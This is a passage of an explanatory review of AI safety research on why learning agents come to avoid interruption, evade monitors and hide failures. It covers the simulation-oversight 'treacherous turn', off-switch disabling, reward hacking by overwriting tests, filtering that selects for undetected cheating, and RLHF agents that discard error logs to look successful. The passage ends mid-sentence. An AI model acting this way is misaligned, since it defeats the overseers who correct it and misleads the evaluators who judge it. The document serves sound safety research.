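| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
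| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |

Q-learning estimates the value of choosing reality at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8, but the agent actually gets −2.6. Experience does not correct the estimate, because each time the supervisor forces an abort, Q-learning attributes the −3 to aborting rather than to exploiting. The agent does occasionally exploit the flaw in reality and collect 3, when a random exploratory move in the simulation satisfies the supervisor.

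Empirical Sarsa learns that acting in reality usually ends in an abort, so it switches to the simulation and exploits the smaller flaw there. It would get three times as much reward by acting in reality without exploiting a flaw, but it never learns this because its update rule doesn't connect its behaviour in the simulation with the aborts in reality.

The evolution strategy learns to behave well only in the simulation, where the supervisor looks, and to use the exploit in reality. It loses 1 point by completing the task in the simulation, which happens in a tenth of episodes, so the average loss is 0.1. In return, its exploits in reality succeed instead of being aborted. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that cooperates while it is weak or under observation and stops when it no longer needs to. But the policy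 is only a table of nine numbers, one for each of three actions in each of three states. It contains no model of a supervisor, let alone of what a supervisor believes. The search kept this combination of behaviours because it scored highest, which makes it a clear case of instrumental stealth. A functional definition of deception would probably still include it, because the good behaviour in the simulation was selected for leading the supervisor to let the exploit through.

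Evolution strategies needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other methods to find this policy. The other three methods started with the honest policy because of how the program broke ties between equal estimates, then moved to policies that earned less.

Langlois and Everitt describe Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa as arguably the best of the four methods, because their agents constantly try to exploit the flaw, which makes the faulty reward obvious. This is useful during development. But these agents behave acceptably in practice only because the supervisor stops them, and they would exploit the flaw in the next episode if the check were removed.

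### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also tested the four algorithms on two puzzles from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, a button disables a tile that may freeze the agent. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* uses a later version of this off-switch test. Under the original rules, a frozen agent keeps losing 1 point per step until step 100, so an interrupted episode returns −100. The direct route therefore averages −29, while the detour to the button averages 38.

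In the other puzzle, the agent passes a flask of whisky on its way to some gold. Drinking the whisky earns 5 points and reaching the gold earns 50, but after drinking, the agent moves at random 90% of the time and struggles to reach the gold. The sensible policy here is to anticipate that the whisky will interfere with later actions, and to avoid it.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa were inconsistent on the off switch, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to unstable training. No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both puzzles, because the mathematics is the same whether a supervisor or an injury overrides the agent, so a method that ignores the first will also ignore the second.

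Ignoring interruptions can cause harm even when the interruptions themselves are harmless. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applied the modified-action model to simulated drones that use memory to track nearby aircraft. When a pilot or safety system temporarily took over, the memory kept updating on manoeuvres the drone's policy had not chosen, and collisions became more likely after the drone regained control. Giving the policy information about the interruption reduced these collisions by 74% in the best design. A drone's policy can therefore need information about interruptions to recover from them, even if its designers don't want it to avoid them.

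### What the training program records

The designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both puzzles by choosing what the program records. Q-learning ignores the override if the program records the action that happened, but takes it into account if the program records the action the agent chose, because the override then becomes part of how the environment responds to that action. In the cleaning example, the estimate for cleaning the tiled room would then be 5, the average of 10 and 0. Driving there would be worth 4.5, and even a Q-learning robot would choose the carpeted room. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the override depends on what the policy would do in the current state, so it could not represent the supervisor in Simulation-Oversight.

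Such details have decided the outcome of real experiments. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an improved version of the DQN, on the off-switch puzzle, and it ignored interruptions as the theory predicts. To get this result, they had to change their program to record the action the interruption imposed. They also limited Rainbow to learning from one step at a time. With three-step updates, it would quickly learn to avoid the whisky, because a longer update includes what the agent actually did after drinking.

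Q-learning's indifference to interruption also depends on the episode continuing afterward. If the program treats an interruption as the end of the episode, there is no next state from which to take the value of the best action, so the lost reward counts in full. Pronovost and colleagues saw this in a method that learns from a supervisor's emergency stops. Even when they set the reward for interventions to zero, the policy learned to avoid interventions at the expense of its task, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by ending the episode but still including the estimated value of the next state in the update.

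The robot in Armstrong's camera model blocks the camera, although its table of values comes from the same kind of equation as Q-learning. It does so because the shutdown in that model is an event in the grid that ends the rewards, and does not replace the robot's action with another.

### Why the on-policy distinction does not explain the results

Researchers first explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by the distinction between off-policy and on-policy methods. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, while Q-learning is off-policy and can learn about the best policy while the agent follows another. Leike and colleagues used this distinction to explain both puzzles. The explanation seems natural because interruptions change the agent's behavior, which would affect the values an on-policy method learns.

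Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it ignores interruptions, as Q-learning does, even though it is on-policy in the sense that it evaluates the agent's current policy. It could be classed as off-policy here, since that policy differs from the behaviour the supervisor allows. But the on-policy/off-policy division would still not explain why Empirical Sarsa retreats to the simulation while evolution strategies learn to pass the supervisor's test, since both learn from what actually happened. The equation that each method is designed to satisfy predicts all four results.

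### Policy gradients and language models

Developers commonly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's parameters directly so that actions from successful attempts become more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and gives each an advantage, which *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) writes as

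A = (Y − μ) / (σ + δ)

Y is the reward for the attempt, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every action in an attempt receives the same advantage. *ECOD* (2026) describes the aim of such training as maximising the expected return from the environment.

GRPO trains a model to maximise reward, the objective that produces both incentives. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. A monitor halts four of them, which earn 0, and the other four succeed and earn 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts have an advantage of about 1 and the halted ones about −1. Training then makes every step of the halted attempts less likely, including whatever triggered the monitor. This suggests that GRPO can teach a model to avoid interruptions that reduce its reward. An older result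 supports this inference. Leike and colleagues trained A2C, a policy-gradient method, alongside Rainbow, and A2C learned to disable the off switch.

A method designed to maximise reward may not do so when someone modifies its actions. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, on a choice between three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1. The environment reversed the agent's preferences, so the actions its policy favoured least happened most often. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the best two actions and earned −0.54, less than Q-learning and Sarsa, which ignored the reversal. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

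A likely reason is that REINFORCE reinforces the actions that happened as if its own policy had chosen them. It does not calculate how a change in the policy would change the supervisor's response. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses a simpler case, in which an intervention that does not depend on the policy replaces an action. The policy then learns only from the remaining steps. If earlier steps are still judged by the reward that follows them, the agent can learn to avoid places where interventions happen.

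It is less clear that a policy-gradient agent would learn to pass a separate inspection. In Simulation-Oversight, the supervisor's test run is not part of the attempt that earns the reward, so the update would give the agent no credit for behaving well in it. A simple policy-gradient agent would probably end up in the simulation, like Empirical Sarsa. This prediction is based on the update rule, and Langlois and Everitt did not test it.

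A monitor can inspect a language model's work during an attempt at a task. Suppose the model writes a plan, the monitor approves it, and the model then exploits a flaw in the task. Training assigns the same advantage to the plan and the exploit, so it can reinforce the harmless-looking plan along with the misconduct.

The way these systems record interruptions probably also encourages avoidance. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes training that masks tool output and updates the model only on text it wrote. If a monitor in such a set-up blocks a command and returns an error message, the command stays in the record as the model wrote it, and the message counts as a response from the environment. Any loss of reward then counts against the command. Even Q-learning responds to interruptions recorded this way.

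Direct evidence on language models is limited. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used GRPO to train models on another of Leike and colleagues' puzzles. In this one, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see when it is. The designers want the agent to take the long way every time, so a hidden score deducts the 30 points for every use of the shortcut, even when the supervisor is absent.

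The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The goal is worth 50, but an agent that always took the shortcut would pay the penalty in half the episodes and average less than 35 on the visible score. The model must therefore have avoided the shortcut in most supervised episodes. The 15-point gap between its scores is what one would expect if it took the shortcut in nearly all the unsupervised ones. In two of three runs, a model half the size scored about 25 and 10, which fits an agent that took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. These are inferences from approximate averages, and Çağatan and Zhao had to stop training the largest model early because of the cost. The experiment also used a penalty and a visible supervisor, so the results are only indirect evidence about interruption.

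Çağatan and Zhao gave the off-switch puzzle to several existing models without training them on it or explaining the rules. One, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, moved straight onto the interruption tile and scored close to the maximum for safety. In its written reasoning, it misidentified the tile as an object to collect, and when the tile shut it down, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

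## How selection produces avoidance with no aim at all

Detection avoidance can become common even among agents that learn nothing, if people keep removing the ones they notice. Suppose the owner of the office building has a thousand cleaning robots whose programs never change. Each month the owner scraps the robots that the guard has caught making noise and replaces them with copies of the rest. The building gets quieter, even though no individual robot becomes quieter or is rewarded for being quiet.

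### The odds of quiet to noisy

Let a be the probability that a quiet robot survives one round of removal, and b the probability that a noisy one does. If there are Q quiet robots and N noisy ones, then on average aQ and bN remain after the round. The odds of quiet to noisy were Q/N and are now

aQ / bN = (a/b) × Q/N

Copying survivors at random to replace the scrapped robots increases both numbers in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the odds. After t rounds, the odds are (a/b)ᵗ times their starting value.

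Suppose quiet robots survive each round with probability 0.99 and noisy ones with probability 0.5, and 1% of the robots are quiet at the start. The ratio of quiet to noisy robots starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.98 per round. After ten rounds it has grown by a factor of about 926, to 9.4 to 1, so about 90% of the robots are quiet. Quiet robots are still less than a quarter of the total after five rounds and become the majority only in the seventh.

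A stricter guard speeds this up:

| Chance that a noisy robot survives a round | Growth in the odds per round | Rounds for quiet robots to go from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 165 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2 |

Only the ratio of a to b matters. If the guard removed half the robots at random, a and b would be equal and the odds would stay at 1 to 99.

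### Training on what the monitor let through

Developers often train a language model on its own attempts at a task. A program or a person discards the bad attempts, and the developers fine-tune the model to make the remaining ones more likely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR and ReST among the methods that follow this pattern. If a monitor halts or flags some attempts, discarding them seems cautious, since the model cannot learn to copy attempts that are left out of its training data.

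But a model's probabilities add up to 1, so making the surviving attempts more likely makes all others less likely. If training reproduces the filtered record exactly, each kind of attempt has a new probability of

old probability × chance of surviving the filter / average chance of surviving

Selection therefore multiplies the odds between any two kinds of attempt by the ratio of their chances of survival, as it did for the robots. Suppose a model that should be fixing a program sometimes cheats. In 99% of those cases it deletes the failing test, and in 1% it rewrites the test so that anything passes. The monitor catches half of the deletions and 1% of the rewrites. After ten rounds of filtering and retraining, about 90% of the remaining cheating consists of rewrites, although nobody rewarded the model for choosing them.

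Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a more exact account of what such training does. Let P be the probability that an attempt passes the filter, which is the sum of the model's probabilities π(y) over all the passing attempts y. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. By the ordinary rules of calculus,

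∇ log P = Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) / P

where the sum again runs over passing attempts. Dividing π(y) by P gives the probability of attempt y among the attempts that pass. The right-hand side is therefore the average of ∇ log π(y) over the surviving data, which is the step that fine-tuning on those data takes. Training only on attempts that pass therefore raises the logarithm of the chance of passing. Davis and Recht's proof concerns correct answers, but it works for any fixed rule that sorts attempts into two groups. If the rule is "the monitor did not flag it", the model is learning to go unflagged.

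Davis and Recht show that when the reward is pass or fail, GRPO, the policy-gradient method discussed above, raises the model's chance of passing, as filtering does. The two methods differ only in how much weight they give to easy and hard tasks. A developer who discards flagged attempts and one who scores them zero are therefore pushing the model in much the same direction.

The result assumes fresh attempts from the current model. For a fixed set of older attempts, *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a weaker result, following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg. Because u ≥ 1 + log u for all positive u, the fine-tuning objective is a lower bound on the expected reward, up to a constant and a scale factor. Training on the filtered set raises this bound.

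Dropping flagged attempts within GRPO has a weaker effect. GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group, so if all the unflagged attempts earned the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. If their rewards differ, the model learns only from the unflagged attempts, and an unflagged cheat that earns full reward gets a higher advantage than an honest attempt that fails.

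*Steering RL Training* (2025) tested this kind of filter on a small language model solving programming problems. The model could get credit for a wrong answer by overwriting the function that was supposed to test it. The filter removed every attempt that did this, but the share of such attempts still slowly rose to 0.9%. A penalty in place of the filter kept it near zero. The likely reason for the rise is that the filter kept attempts that overwrote the function but also contained a correct answer, and these reinforced the habit of overwriting. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that when the monitor is imperfect, dropping flagged attempts can keep a model from learning new ways around some monitors, but cheating that the monitor already misses still spreads.

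### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

The computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered this kind of selection while studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations and compete for space in a computer. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe the case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers.

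Ofria's organisms ran faster, and so copied themselves faster, if they performed certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how populations become robust to harmful mutations, and improvements in copying speed would have confused the result. So he had the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

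Copying rates should then have stayed flat, but after a while they began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test registered no improvement. In the main environment, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising, because organisms evolved that performed the tasks that made them faster only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test. Such mutants could still spread, because each faced the test only once, while its advantage lasted for as long as its descendants copied themselves accurately. If the test removes half of a variant's members and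 the survivors then multiply 10% faster per generation than their rivals, they make up the loss in a little over seven generations.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because it measured copying rates in the environment where they mattered.

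Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, counts the case as a real example of Bostrom's treacherous turn because the unwanted trait disappeared during the test and returned afterwards. But Bostrom describes an AI that realises good behaviour will get it released, and Ofria's organisms could not realise anything. Those that happened to stall on certain inputs left descendants, and the others were deleted. The evidence is limited because Lehman and colleagues report Ofria's recollections without saying how many organisms stalled or how quickly the trait spread.

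### Parasites that a test cannot see

Some malaria parasites now escape a widely used medical test, though they have no nervous system with which to plan. The rapid tests used in most of Africa detect HRP2, a protein that the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* releases into the blood. Health workers treat patients who test positive. A parasite without the hrp2 gene makes no HRP2, so its host may test negative, go untreated and pass the parasite on.

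For *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (2021), Feleke, Reichert and colleagues gave two rapid tests to 12,572 people in Ethiopia with symptoms of malaria. One of the tests also looked for a second protein of the same parasite, which exposed infections that the HRP2 tests missed. Of the 2,714 people with any positive result for the parasite, 361 (13.3%) had the second protein but no detectable HRP2. Genetic analysis of a sample of these cases showed that the hrp2 gene was missing in about 73%. Feleke and colleagues multiplied the two percentages to estimate that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of infections because of the deletion. The estimate was 14.9% in the Tigray region and 1.1% in Gambella. The World Health Organization advises countries to change tests when this figure exceeds 5%.

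The parasites' DNA suggests that the deletion spread recently and fast. Parasites without hrp2 had almost identical DNA for a long stretch beside the gap, as expected if they shared an ancestor so recent that genetic mixing had not yet broken the stretch up. A related gene, hrp3, was also often missing, but the DNA around that gap varied much more. Many HRP2 tests react weakly to the HRP3 protein, so a parasite that has lost only hrp2 may still test positive. Feleke and colleagues propose that parasites lost hrp3 first, for some other reason, and that testing then strongly favoured those that also lost hrp2.

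The deletion seems to make the parasites spread less well. Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, fitted a model of malaria transmission to data from Ethiopia and Eritrea. They estimated that parasites without hrp2 contribute 96.4% as much to new infections each day as ordinary ones. Without the tests, they would slowly become less common. An earlier version of the same study measures selection as the slope of the log odds over time. In the robots' case, that slope would be log(a/b).

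*Modelling the drivers of the spread of Plasmodium falciparum hrp2 gene deletions* (Watson, Slater and colleagues, 2017), which describes an earlier model, found the strongest selection where malaria is rare and many people seek treatment. This makes sense because treatment removes the detectable parasites. Where malaria is common, a patient is also more likely to carry several strains at once, and an ordinary strain can trigger the test and lead to treatment for all the strains.

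Testing cannot explain every case, because parasites without these genes are common in South America, where rapid tests have rarely guided treatment. Feleke and colleagues also surveyed people in a single season, so they did not observe the increase directly. Their evidence for selection by testing is the DNA pattern, which strongly indicates that the deletions spread rapidly but is weaker evidence that testing was the cause.

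### Crickets that fell silent

In Hawaii, the parasitoid fly *Ormia ochracea* acts as a monitor of male field crickets. The males sing to attract mates, and female flies find them by the sound and leave larvae that burrow into the cricket and kill it. In 2003, researchers on Kauai found males with flat wings that make almost no sound. According to *Rapid parallel adaptation despite gene flow in silent crickets* (2021), flat-winged males went from 0% to over 95% of the males there in about 20 to 30 generations, and now make up all of them. *Field cricket genome reveals the footprint of recent, abrupt adaptation* (2019) reports that nearly all males had flat wings in fewer than 20 generations. Crickets have three or four generations a year, so the change took about a decade or less.

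In *Genomic signatures of adaptation across a landscape of crickets*, Rayner, Yusuf and colleagues (2026) measured the danger of singing at 11 sites. In 489 ten-minute trials, recordings of cricket song drew 415 flies, while the same number of silent traps drew one. Earlier dissections found larvae in fewer than 1% of flat-winged males and over 30% of males that could sing.

But silence also makes it harder for males to mate, because females use song to find and choose a mate. Rayner and colleagues estimate that protection from flies alone would give silent males 2.08 times the reproductive success of singers, while the loss of song alone would reduce it to 0.61 times. Multiplying these gives a net advantage of 1.27. If the ratio of silent to singing males grew by that factor each generation, silent males would go from 1% to 90% of males in about 29 generations. At the site with the most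 dangerous flies, the net advantage was 2.26, and the same change would take about nine generations. These times are rough and probably too short, because females carry the gene without being affected by it.

The advantage of silence also depends on the fly being present. At one site on Kauai, recorded song attracted only one fly in 36 trials. Silent males there have the drawbacks of silence and almost none of the benefit. Rayner and colleagues estimate their relative success at 0.61, so selection should favour song. Selection may likewise fail to favour quiet agents if the monitor rarely acts and quietness makes them worse at their work.

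Neither species aims to mislead anyone. The parasite has lost a gene, and the cricket's wings are poorly suited to singing. Some flat-winged males can still rub their wings together, but the sound is barely louder than the background noise. Both are examples of passive deception, like the stick insect's shape, whereas Ofria's organisms responded to what was in front of them.

### Fixing whatever looks bad

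AI developers can apply the same selection without a formal filter. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that engineers normally make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. This stops working if the fixes make problems harder to see.

Wentworth's example is a software executive who pays developers for changes that reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The easiest way to do this is to stop the software from reporting errors. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but the software fails silently and customers are no better off. Some developers might do this knowingly, but it can also happen without anyone intending it. If the executive reversed every change that raised the number of messages, changes that fixed errors and changes that hid them would both remain.

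Wentworth makes the same complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters consistently miss some kinds of mistakes, and training favours those over the ones they catch. This can happen even if the model isn't very capable. Wentworth expects developers to see early problems, train them away without finding their cause, and be left with problems that are hard to notice.

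This is partly right, but the effect on safety depends on which other robots survive. Suppose that of the thousand robots, 900 break nothing, 90 break furniture noisily and 10 break it quietly. Noisy breakers survive each round with probability 0.5, and all the others with probability 0.99. After ten rounds, the share of robots that break furniture has fallen from 10% to 1.1%, which is an improvement. But 99% of the remaining breakers are quiet, so the guard's detection rate has fallen from 45% to about 1.5%, even though the guard is as attentive as before.

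Wentworth accepts that training against visible problems probably fixes some of them in the short run. The longer run depends on whether hidden misconduct has an advantage over good conduct as well as over visible misconduct. In the example, it has no advantage over good conduct, so the quiet breakers stay at about 1% however long the owner continues. Now suppose careless robots clean faster, so the owner makes 10% more copies of each surviving breaker than of each careful robot. Breakers would be 2.8% of the total after ten rounds and 57% after fifty. Reward hacking is usually like this second case, because cheating gets more reward than honest work.

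One objection is that companies and governments have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and have survived. Wentworth replies that large organisations are full of hidden problems, which often come to light only after a disaster, and that past disasters were too small to end humanity. Survival so far is therefore weak evidence of safety. But organisations also have a remedy, because auditors, customers and accidents reveal failures that a dashboard leaves out. Likewise, an owner who checked the furniture once a month would find the quiet breakers even if the guard had heard nothing.

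### What selection needs

Selection can spread only a variant that already exists, because multiplying odds of zero by any number gives zero. According to *Temporal genomics in Hawaiian crickets reveals compensatory intragenomic coadaptation during adaptive evolution*, the fly lived alongside Kauai's crickets for over a decade before flat wings appeared there. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* (2025) reports that parasites without hrp2 and hrp3 were already circulating in Ethiopia in 2009, before rapid tests were in wide use. Similarly, Davis and Recht argue that training a language model on passing answers cannot begin if neither the model nor the engineer can produce one.

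Chance also matters when the number of tries is small. If 1% of possible robots are quiet, an owner who tries twenty has an 82% chance of getting no quiet ones. A language model that would use some trick once in a million attempts will probably not show it in ten thousand. But a language model starts with a huge range of behaviour learned from its training text, so many tricks are probably present at low rates. Training can also produce new variants more readily than mutation does, because adjusting a model towards one successful attempt changes how it acts in other situations.

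Selection also takes many rounds to produce avoidance unless the monitor is strict. Reinforcement learning has many rounds. The runs in *Steering RL Training* lasted 200 steps of 256 attempts each, although each step moves the model only slightly towards the surviving attempts. A company choosing among finished models has far fewer rounds. If 1% of candidates misbehave quietly and 99% misbehave noisily, and a test passes all of the quiet ones and half of the noisy ones, the first candidate to pass has only a 2% chance of being quiet. If the test passes just 1% of the noisy ones, that chance is 50% after a single round.

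Finally, the trait must pass to the next round. Fine-tuning passes it on directly, because the model that makes the next attempts has been trained on the surviving ones. A new model trained from scratch may not inherit a quirk that its predecessor had by chance, but it may inherit one that came from data or methods they share. Some attempts are quiet only because of their circumstances. For example, a robot may pass the filter only because it worked on carpet, and copying it won't make the next one quieter on tiles.

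Stopping a released model has no selective effect by itself, because its parameters stay the same and its next session starts the same way. Selection occurs if the company trains a later version on the model's logs and leaves out the stopped sessions.

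## How evaluators who see only part of the outcome reward concealment

An agent can learn to hide its failures even if nobody stops it or discards its work, as long as its reward comes from a person who sees only part of what it did. Suppose the owner of the office building dismisses the guard and scores the robot each morning by looking into the rooms from the corridor. From there, a room with its dust in the bin looks the same as a room with its dust under the rug, so both earn the same score. If sweeping dust under the rug is quicker, the robot can finish more rooms in a night that way, and training will favour it.

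### Training from human judgements

Developers can't write a formula for a helpful answer or a clear summary, so they often train language models on people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which they prefer from pairs of attempts at a task. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each attempt a score. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its attempts score highly.

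The standard theory of RLHF assumes that an evaluator prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G_A − G_B)))

Here G_A and G_B are the returns of the two attempts, and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better one. When β is 1 and one attempt's return is higher by 2, the evaluator chooses that attempt about 88% of the time. The reward model reverses this calculation, so if evaluators choose A 88% of the time, it scores A higher by 2. With enough comparisons, it recovers every return up to a shared constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

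Training on human judgements works only if the evaluators know what happened. In 2017, OpenAI researchers including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano used such judgements to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators rewarded it based on what they saw.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a general theory of this kind of mistake in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They point out that people who rate a chatbot's answer usually haven't seen the web pages it read, and that software assistants do much of their work in the background. In their model, an evaluator sees part of an attempt, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the attempt by the return they expect given that belief. The reward model therefore learns how good each attempt looks to the evaluator,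 and training on it teaches the agent to make its attempts look good.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues compare G, the true return of an attempt, with G_obs, the return the evaluator would expect after seeing the visible part. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which an attempt looks better than it is, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it looks worse:

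E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Averaged over all of a policy's attempts, these give

apparent return = true return + E⁺ − E⁻

A policy can therefore look better without doing better work, by making the evaluator overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

Compared with another policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the evaluator and has a higher average overestimation error. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true return. Giving people accurate information is usually good, but Lang and colleagues illustrate how it can become overjustification with the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour going through last week's work, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next step.

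Their main theorem covers cases where the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. In these cases, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. This follows from the equation above because the best-looking policy has a lower true return but a higher apparent return, so the evaluator must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator and that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons. It does not estimate how large the evaluator's errors will be.

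These definitions refer to the evaluator's mistakes, not the agent's aims, so deceptive inflation is deception in the functional sense. The definitions even cover events outside the agent's control. Lang and colleagues give examples in which the policy that looks best to the evaluator hides bad luck, or gives up some reward to reveal good luck.

### Hiding a failed installation

In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try with a short addition to the command that discards error messages. A normal attempt leaves a message in the log whether it succeeds or fails. If the agent discards the errors, a success still leaves its message, but a failure leaves nothing, so the log looks as if the agent had stopped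 after the drivers.

Stopping adds nothing to the return. A failure that appears in the log lowers the return by 5, and a hidden failure lowers it by 5 + r, where r is the extra penalty for hiding it. A reward that explicitly punishes detected lies would subtract r when the agent is caught, but here r does not depend on being caught, because the evaluator can only suspect which case occurred.

Let p be that suspicion: the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. The evaluator then values the silent log at

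−p(5 + r) + (1 − p) × 0 = −p(5 + r)

A log with an error message is worth −5. Hiding a failure looks better than admitting it when p(5 + r) is less than 5, or

p < 5 / (5 + r)

The threshold is 5/10, or 50%, for r = 5 and 5/25, or 20%, for r = 20. Suppose the evaluator's suspicion is 30%. With r = 5, the evaluator scores a hidden failure at −3 and an open one at −5, so the agent learns to hide its failures. A hidden failure is worth −10, so the evaluator overestimates it by 7. With r = 20, the evaluator scores a hidden failure at −7.5, so the agent learns to leave its errors in the log. If the evaluator minds hidden failures no more than open ones, r is zero and hiding scores better than openness at any suspicion below 100%.

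Lang and colleagues tested the formula with a simulated evaluator. They trained a reward model on the evaluator's choices and calculated which policy would get the highest reward from that model. As they varied the suspicion and the penalty, the policy switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the values the formula predicts. The simulated evaluator follows the theory's assumptions, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that people behave this way.

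Unlike the formula for interruption, this one includes a term for what someone believes. But that belief affects the agent only through the agent's reward, so hiding errors here is still instrumental stealth.

### When the evaluator is too suspicious

A more suspicious evaluator stops the agent from hiding failures, but it also underestimates an agent that had nothing to hide. Suppose CUDA is so unlikely to install that the agent should stop after the drivers. If it does, it leaves the same log as an agent that hid a failed installation. With r = 20 and a suspicion of 30%, the evaluator estimates that stopping is worth −7.5, which is worse than failing openly. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to have it appear in the log. This is called overjustification, because the agent does worse work to avoid being underestimated.

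Another of Lang and colleagues' examples shows that sometimes no level of trust is right. An agent has to install NumPy, a numerical computing package, and normal logging records only failures. The agent can also ask for a long log that confirms success, which the evaluator would rather not read. A success is worth 5, a failure −1 and a success with the long log, say, 4. If installation works half the time, the true average value is 2 for a normal attempt, 1.5 for an attempt with the long log and 0 for skipping NumPy.

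But skipping leaves the same log as a normal success. An evaluator who is 90% confident that silence means success values skipping at 4.5, so the agent learns to skip. At 10% confidence, the evaluator values skipping at 0.5, so the agent learns to use the long log. The agent's choice changes at 30% confidence. The normal attempt never looks best to the evaluator, because skipping produces the same silence without the risk of a recorded failure.

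A partial view alone isn't enough to cause these faults. Lang and colleagues show that if evaluators knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true returns would agree on average, even if the evaluators saw nothing. For example, an agent that always attempts CUDA and throws away the errors leaves a silent log only when it has failed. An evaluator who knew this would set p to 1, and hiding would no longer benefit the agent for any r above zero. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and RLHF makes it harder to approach, because a reward model still reflects how suspicious people were when they made their comparisons, even after the agent's behavior changes.

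Developers cannot always correct for an evaluator's beliefs, even if they know them precisely. Successful CUDA installations look the same whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so developers can learn from people's choices only what they think of the two cases on average. When Lang and colleagues built the evaluator's beliefs into the training, the agent found the truly best policy in three of four tests but still hid its errors in the fourth.

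### Tests with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training of this kind misleads real people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

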